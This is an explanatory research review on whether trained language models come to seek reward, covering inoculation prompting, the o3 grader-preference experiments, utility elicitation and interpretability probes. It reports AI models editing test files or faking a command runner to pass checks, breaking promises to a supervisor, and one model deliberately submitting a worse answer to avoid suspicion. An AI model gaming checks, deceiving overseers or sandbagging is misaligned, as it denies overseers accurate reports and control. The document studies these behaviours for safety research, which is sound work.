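| GPT-4.1 | Another model's answers | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Its own answers | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model's answers, written without reasoning | 18.4% |
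| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model's answers, written after reasoning that the researchers removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model's answers, with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

After training on its own answers, GPT-4.1 showed no misalignment when given harmless or opposite versions of the instruction. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated the trivia experiment with Qwen3-32B and found only 3 misaligned answers in 721. Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own answers, often including its reasoning, so the problem may be smaller there than in the Hitler experiment. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning directly.

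The return of the bad behaviour suggests that a model that behaves well after inoculation may have acquired the same bad tendency as an uninoculated model, with a condition attached, rather than better final motives. The experiments still show that identical training answers can produce differently organised models, since the uninoculated model misbehaves in general and the inoculated model misbehaves mainly when something resembles the cue.

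### Did the model's beliefs change instead?

The instruction may change what a model believes about itself without changing what it wants. A model that cheats without permission might conclude that it is the kind of AI that cheats, and its pretraining may have linked that kind of AI with malice and deceit. A model that cheats with permission has no reason to draw this conclusion. On this reading, the broader misbehaviour follows from the model's description of itself.

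Tan and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. An instruction that already makes the model likely to answer in Spanish makes a Spanish answer less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. Wichers and colleagues found some support for this. In four of the five cases they checked, instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training also tended to prevent more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But the method can be sensitive to wording in a way that neither account easily explains. In a task where models learned to agree with users about maths, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct."

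If a model can learn to cheat without becoming malicious because it believes cheating is acceptable, it should not matter whether that belief comes from an instruction or from earlier training. Jose and Stastny tested this prediction by having AI models write about 56,000 documents in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws, then training Llama on them. After this training, Llama's answers favoured reward hacking, applied the idea to related questions and stayed consistent when challenged. It also rated its own cheating more favourably.

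Next, they rewarded it for cheating without the inoculating instruction. It became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and misconduct, despite their description of it. Documents could also create a new association. After reading that AI systems which cheat tend to judge actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat cited consequences much more often when explaining its moral judgments. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone.

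This is good evidence against the simplest version of the belief reading, in which the model only has to say and argue that cheating is fine. It doesn't rule out a deeper belief that the documents failed to change, or a change in self-description that the model doesn't report. The experiment also used only one model and one set of problems, and much more training on documents might have worked.

Even if the rival reading is right, the same reward has still produced different motivational structures, because an instrumental motive depends on beliefs as well as on a further goal. If two models both want to do what their developers want, but only one believes its developers want it to cheat, only that model has an instrumental motive to cheat. The rival reading would undermine the stronger claim that inoculation changes what a model wants for its own sake, but none of these experiments establishes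 that claim.

### When does a model start to reason about reward?

A model's starting point and the range of its tasks might also decide whether it comes to seek reward. The mathematical model from March 2026 that links varied tasks to reasoning about reward makes this idea more exact. Let *p* be the share of an AI's responses that include reasoning about reward, *A* the average reward of those responses and *B* the average reward of the rest. The AI's average reward on a task is

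*R* = *pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*.

Training can raise *R* by changing any of the three. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reasoning about reward is rare but helpful, so *p* is 0.01, *A* is 0.6 and *B* is 0.3. Each quantity lies between 0 and 1, and training changes it through an underlying score. If all the scores are equally easy to change, the push on the score for *p* is

*p*(1 − *p*)(*A* − *B*) ≈ 0.003,

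and the push on the score for *B* is

(1 − *p*)*B*(1 − *B*) ≈ 0.21.

The AI is therefore improving at the task in its usual way about 70 times as fast as it is taking up reasoning about reward. Such reasoning may no longer have any advantage by the time it could become common.

Now suppose there are many tasks, and a tendency to reason about reward carries over completely from one to another, while ordinary skill does not carry over at all. The pushes towards reasoning about reward add up across tasks, and with 70 tasks their total matches the push on ordinary skill in each task. If *p* had started at 0.001, about 700 tasks would have been needed. This is roughly why the model predicts that the rarer such reasoning is at first, the more varied training has to be before it takes over.

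The prediction also assumes that the effects of different tasks simply add up. The simulations covered up to 10,000 tasks of differing similarity, but the author rescaled the similarities to get results in a convenient range, so the trend is more informative than any particular number of tasks. The author had not yet tested the trend on language models. Even if it holds, it won't show whether an AI wants reward as a means or as an end.

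An experiment from June 2026 gives some reason to doubt that varied training reliably produces a general desire for reward. Researchers trained two models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, on many coding tasks that left room for cheating. Both models learned to cheat without being taught how beforehand. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and on one kind of task it replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on some kinds of task that were not in their training.

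But the two models showed almost none of the broader misconduct that MacDiarmid and colleagues had found. Both scored about zero on six tests from that study, except on one that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Both were capable of emergent misalignment, since training them to imitate insecure code produced it. Perhaps it matters that nobody had taught them about reward hacking as a single named concept, or that they needed many different tricks instead of two or three. The researchers also admit that their training may have been too weak.

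The researchers also tried the reverse of inoculation, telling the models that cheating was a sign of a broken and misaligned AI while still rewarding the cheating. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered. After about 50 more training steps, the models were no more misaligned than before, and the warning never appeared in their reasoning. So an instruction during training doesn't always change what a model learns from a reward, and one that the model ignores may change very little.

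The uneven cheating is some evidence about means-end structure. If the models had wanted reward in general and could recognise chances to get it, they should have cheated more on nearly every new task that allowed it. Instead, the cheating increased mostly on coding tasks and on tasks where it was fairly obvious how to raise the score. In one maze task, a model could search the computer's files for the one that calculated its score. It rarely searched, but when it did, it exploited what it found. This again looks more like a patchwork than a strong desire for reward, although the training had slightly penalised long answers, which might have taught a model that wanted reward not to search for long.

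## Can tests on a finished model reveal its means-end structure?

A model that cheats on some new tasks but not on others may want reward and miss some chances to get it, or it may only have picked up a few tricks. Watching it on more tasks might not show which. Psychologists had a similar problem with rats, and solved it by spoiling the food and seeing whether the rats still pressed the lever. Reward is hard to spoil for a language model, but researchers can change what the model believes about how to get it. If it writes programs in a certain style because it thinks the grader likes that style, it should switch when led to think the grader likes a different one.

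Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The "grader" includes whatever scores the model in an evaluation or monitors it after release.

### Teaching a model about its grader

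The easiest way to change a model's beliefs is to put the new information in the prompt, but this didn't work well when Højmark and colleagues tried it. One model decided to do what the user wanted because it expected graders to reward that. Another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap. The size of the effect also depended on whether the information appeared in the user's message or in the developer's instructions.

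So they changed the model's beliefs by further training instead. An AI model wrote about 4,600 documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers, set in a world where, for example, OpenAI's automated code grader gives higher scores to programs that use double quotation marks. They then trained the model under test to predict these documents, much as in pre-training. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on that information, because the model might then simply imitate that AI.

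Most of the tests concern three choices of coding style: whether a program uses double or single quotation marks, whether it builds a list with a loop or a one-line "comprehension", and whether it catches errors or stops when one occurs. Højmark and colleagues chose these because none has a correct answer, so a change in style should mostly reflect whose preference the model is following.

### Why the grader needs an opponent

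Suppose a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks and starts using them. It may want to please the grader, or it may want to please its users and have guessed that they like whatever the grader likes. Højmark and colleagues call this kind of guess "belief transfer", and it spoiled their early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European regulation that required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership would want to comply with European law, and wrote comprehensions. Every model they tried changed its behaviour by about the same amount, whichever authority the documents described.

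Their solution was to make the authorities disagree. For a feature *f*, such as double quotation marks, they train two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader *G* prefers *f* and that another authority *D* prefers the alternative, ¬*f*. The other copy learns the reverse. If *R* is the share of a copy's programs that have the feature, the "log-odds gap" is

Δ = logit *R*(*G* prefers *f*, *D* prefers ¬*f*) − logit *R*(*G* prefers ¬*f*, *D* prefers *f*),

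where logit *R* = ln[*R*/(1 − *R*)]. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. For example, if it uses double quotation marks 80% of the time when the grader likes them and 50% of the time when the grader doesn't, the gap is ln 4 − ln 1, or about 1.4.

A raw difference in percentages would be misleading for features that are already very common or very rare, since a style that appears in 98% of programs can rise by only two points. In log-odds, a rise from 90% to 97.3% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 80%, because both multiply the odds by four. (To avoid infinite values when a feature appears always or never, the researchers add one imaginary program with the feature and one without.)

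The grader's opponents were users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European regulators. The regulators served as a control, because a model has little reason to think about them while writing code.

### Testing the test

To check that the method could identify whom a model was trying to please, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. One was trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, each version favored the preferences of the party it was trained to please over those of every other party tested. For example, the share of the grader-pleasing version's programs that used comprehensions was 81 percentage points higher when the grader liked comprehensions and users didn't than when the preferences were reversed.

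The user-pleasing version did less well, siding slightly with the grader against users on three other sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to how they trained it, not to the test. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, so the training had to overcome that, and it did move the gap towards users. This explanation is reasonable, but someone testing an unfamiliar model would not know that one was needed. Comparing two versions of a model is therefore safer than inferring a motive from a single gap.

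To train all three versions, the researchers rewrote the models' reasoning so that it treated pleasing the chosen authority as an intrinsic goal. The validation therefore can't show whether a model that pleased the grader as a means to something else would look any different.

### What happened during o3's training

The main experiment used four copies of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a long run of reinforcement learning aimed only at improving its capabilities. The copies had no safety training, so the results don't describe the released o3. The researchers made 36 retrained versions of each copy, to cover every pair of authorities and every style, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

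On average, the late copy sided with the grader over users, leadership and regulators more strongly than the early copy did. The gaps among those three changed much less. Later copies might simply have been better at absorbing documents or readier to obey any authority, but either would have widened those gaps too. The trend was weaker on some tasks. On coding problems that also posed an ethical dilemma, the researchers estimated only a 17% probability that the gap between grader and users had grown.

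They then tested a choice with higher stakes. The model needed an editing tool to finish a programming task, but a supervisor would give it permission to use the tool only if it promised never to do so. It could then keep the promise and fail the task, or break the promise and finish. Some versions had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often they broke the promise, with log-odds gaps calculated from the percentages.

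| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late copy was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from the documents, so the 9% figure is more informative. The model became much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. With the early copy, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they all brought honesty to mind. A separate scenario, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

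Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained by rewarding them for writing programs that passed tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5.

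The result for gpt-oss-120b is good evidence that the model had learned more than a few tricks. A habit of editing test files would not explain why a model replaces its loops with comprehensions when told that a grader likes comprehensions. Kimi's small shift is easier to reconcile with a collection of separate, narrow motives.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes a failed attempt to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. Højmark and colleagues had warned that they needed many attempts to find documents and settings that worked, so a negative result in a new model could mean either that its training did not produce reward-seeking or that the test missed it. Their own evidence for growth during training comes from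 a single run of one model family.

### What else could explain the gap?

Making the authorities disagree prevents belief transfer only if the model considers both preferences. On the four main sets of coding tasks, the o3 copies often mentioned the grader's preference in their reasoning but hardly ever mentioned anyone else's. In one example, the late copy recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks, forgot that OpenAI's leadership liked double ones, and used single. A model that wanted to please the leadership might also use single quotation marks if it remembered only the grader's preference and took that preference as a sign of good code.

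The researchers have a partial reply. The models could usually state the other authorities' preferences when asked directly, and each of the three specially trained versions of gpt-oss-120b remembered its own authority's preferences best. So a model may think of the grader because it cares about the grader. That seems plausible, though people also remember things for reasons unrelated to what they want. The objection applies less to the promise, which the model makes during the task and doesn't have to recall from a document. In one transcript, the late copy recalled the leadership's view of broken commitments, noted that it was about to deceive the supervisor, and went ahead because it expected the grader to check whether the tests passed.

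Later copies also reasoned about the documents more often, which could have widened the gap without any change in motive. When the researchers counted only samples in which the copy recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap with the grader still grew. But this left very few samples from the early copy, at most 1.1% of its samples on each of the ten tasks the researchers had added to the original four.

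The models may also have recognised the documents as fake. The researchers searched about 80,000 samples for signs of suspicion and found one, in which a model wondered whether the information about grading was a red herring. But a model could be suspicious without writing it down, and Højmark and colleagues are unsure that the method will work on more capable models. Training on the documents might have changed the models in unintended ways, and the researchers did not compare the models' behaviour before and after training on a wide range of unrelated prompts.

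Most of the tasks were short, and the test compares only the authorities it includes. The late copy might, for instance, care even more about OpenAI's published rules for its models than about the grader. Still, the difference between 87% and 9% is hard to explain unless the late copy's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. No record of o3's rewards could have provided this evidence about the present structure of the late copy's motives.

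### Wanting reward, or wanting what reward brings

On the present-structure view, the late copy's motive to keep its promise was at least partly instrumental, since much of its force depended on the copy's belief that the grader rewarded honesty. We also want to know whether the motive to please the grader is instrumental. A fitness-seeker has that motive for its own sake, while a schemer has it because it expects high scores to protect its goals from further training. Both would follow the grader's preferences and so produce a large gap, and Højmark and colleagues say their definition doesn't distinguish the two.

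A third kind of model would do the same. It might want to do each task correctly and treat the grader as the authority on what counts as correct, as a student might treat an exam's official answers. From the documents, it would learn that users and OpenAI's leadership disagree with the grader, but not that the grader is wrong. This explains quotation marks better than it explains knowingly deceiving a supervisor.

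To separate fitness-seekers from schemers, researchers could change the model's beliefs about what high scores lead to while keeping its beliefs about what the grader rewards the same. They could write three sets of documents and retrain copies of the model on each set, along with the usual documents about conflicting preferences. The table shows how we would expect three models, each with only one motive, to behave.

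| What the model learns about scores | Wants high scores for their own sake | Wants to be reinforced, for its own sake | Wants influence after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers record them and do nothing else | Follows the grader | Loses interest | Loses interest |
| Developers use them to train the model, then delete it | Follows the grader | Follows the grader | Loses interest |
| Developers use them to train the model, then release it | Follows the grader | Follows the grader | Follows the grader |

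As an invented example, suppose the log-odds gap is 4 when the model expects release. If it stays at 4 when the model expects deletion, the desire to please the grader doesn't seem to depend on later influence. If it falls to 0, the desire seems strictly instrumental, and if it falls to 2, the motive may be mixed. The middle row is needed because a model that loses interest in unused scores might be a schemer or might care only about being reinforced.

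This experiment would be easier to interpret if the gap fell than if it didn't. A schemer that doubted the documents would have good reason to keep pleasing the grader, in case its scores still mattered. A schemer might also seek high scores because of a stored conclusion, without thinking about why it wanted them. Giving the model time to reason, or first asking it to explain what its scores will be used for, might help with the stored conclusion but not with the doubt.

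A fall could also mislead, since a model might just think less about a grader whose scores nobody uses. Researchers could check whether it still recalled the grader's preferences as often. They would also need to validate the method by training one model to please the grader as an end in itself and another to please it only as a means to a later goal, and seeing whether the results differed. Højmark and colleagues' grader-pleasing version of gpt-oss-120b could serve as the first model.

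### Asking a model what it prefers

A simpler approach is to ask. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made them choose one of each pair. They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ*ₓ* and a variance σ*ₓ*², which allows for inconsistent answers, and the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

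P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ[(μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

The choices of larger models fitted this scheme better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Such consistency is some evidence of stable preferences, but a model could have perfectly consistent preferences without wanting anything as a means.

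Mazeika and colleagues therefore also measured "instrumentality", by checking whether a model values situations according to the outcomes they are likely to lead to. Suppose passing the tests brings reward 90% of the time and failing brings it 10% of the time. If a model gives reward a utility of 1 and no reward 0, and cares about passing only as a means to reward, passing should have a utility of 0.9 and failing 0.1. Larger models' utilities fitted this sort of pattern more closely.

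A close fit doesn't show that one preference depends on the other. A model that wanted to pass for its own sake might also give passing a utility of 0.9. The pattern could also come from human writing, in which people who want promotions tend to speak well of hard work. A more informative test would be to tell the model that passing no longer brings reward and then ask again. If passing is only a means to reward, its utility should fall to that of failing.

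Even that would reveal only how the model answers questions. When Højmark and colleagues asked the user-pleasing version of gpt-oss-120b whom it was trying to please, it named users 82% of the time, but it sided slightly with the grader on three of the four sets of coding tasks. The models that Mazeika and colleagues tested could also answer one way and act another, since they had to reply with only "A" or "B" and nothing depended on the answer.

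### Looking for the grader inside the network

Anthropic has looked for signs of reward-seeking in the internal activity of its models. Højmark and colleagues summarise the results, which Anthropic published in its 2026 "system cards", the reports that accompany new models. In about 5% of the training episodes sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs that the model was thinking about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Claude Fable 5's internal representations of tasks that were easy to cheat on differed from its representations of other tasks, and the difference grew during training.

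These findings show that a model can represent its grader without writing about it, but not that the representation influences what the model does. *Before the Choice* (2026), which discusses how to study whether language models anticipate the future, makes the general point that a model can encode possible outcomes without using them to decide.

Anthropic went further with Fable 5 by "steering" the model. Researchers found a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to thinking about graders, then pushed the activity the other way as the model worked. The model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This is the right kind of evidence for the causal criterion, because the researchers altered the representation and checked whether the behaviour survived. But the changes were mostly to superficial habits of style and presentation that graders had encouraged. If the model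 had been behaving well only because it was thinking about graders, we might have expected a large increase in bad behaviour, but Anthropic didn't see one.

Steering can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to what the direction represents. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute steered the open model GLM-5 to stop it from noticing that it was in a test, which changed how often it used blackmail. But directions taken from unrelated contrasts, such as where a book was placed, changed the rate just as much. Any claim that a motive depends on a representation of the grader therefore needs a comparison with steering along irrelevant directions of similar strength.

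*Before the Choice* describes a way of making decisions that lies between using stored values and working out the consequences of each action. An agent can store predictions of which situations usually follow from which, and combine them with whatever it wants at the moment. Suppose a coding model has stored the prediction that passing leads to reward. If it stopped wanting reward, it would lose interest in passing at once. But if someone told it that passing no longer brought reward, it might keep trying to pass until the stored prediction changed. A thorough test would include both experiments, because the model's motive would look instrumental in one that changed what it wanted and final in one that changed only what it had heard about the grader.

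### What models write about their graders

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and some of that reasoning is about graders. Højmark and colleagues found such reasoning in 30 to 32% of transcripts from the early and late copies of o3, on tasks designed to bring it out. In one transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but a note in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the late copy chose to satisfy the grader. In another, a model described evaluators and graders as its highest priority, above users. Anthropic reports that a version of Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers to a task and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

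This is useful evidence that models can have such thoughts, but it seldom reveals how their motives are arranged. Claude Mythos might have wanted the score for its own sake, wanted to avoid retraining, or just followed a familiar story about how cheats avoid getting caught. Wording is also a poor guide, because a model that writes about its "score" might want a good mark, the approval the mark expresses, or something it expects the mark to bring.

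Reasoning about the future effects of training would be more informative, since a schemer must at some point connect its present scores with its later influence. In October 2026 Apollo Research published a study of such reasoning, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. If a model mentioned these effects just before it chose to please a grader, that would be some evidence that it was doing so as a means. It would be stronger evidence if the model stopped when it learned that training was over.

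The absence of such reasoning is harder to interpret. The o3 copies took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42% of transcripts, more often than they wrote about graders, so they must sometimes have taken these actions without mentioning the grader. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least 93.9% of the outputs from each of six open models contained no sign that the model had noticed it was being tested. We can't tell from the outputs alone how often a model had noticed but didn't mention it.

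Training may also make the reasoning harder to read. Models trained by reinforcement sometimes drift into odd or apparently meaningless language as they reason. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that rewarding only correct answers puts no limit on this drift, and found that it arises when a model has to learn kinds of reasoning it couldn't do before. Koller also proved that developers cannot limit the drift without limiting the model's expected reward, so they may have to accept a less capable model to keep its reasoning readable.
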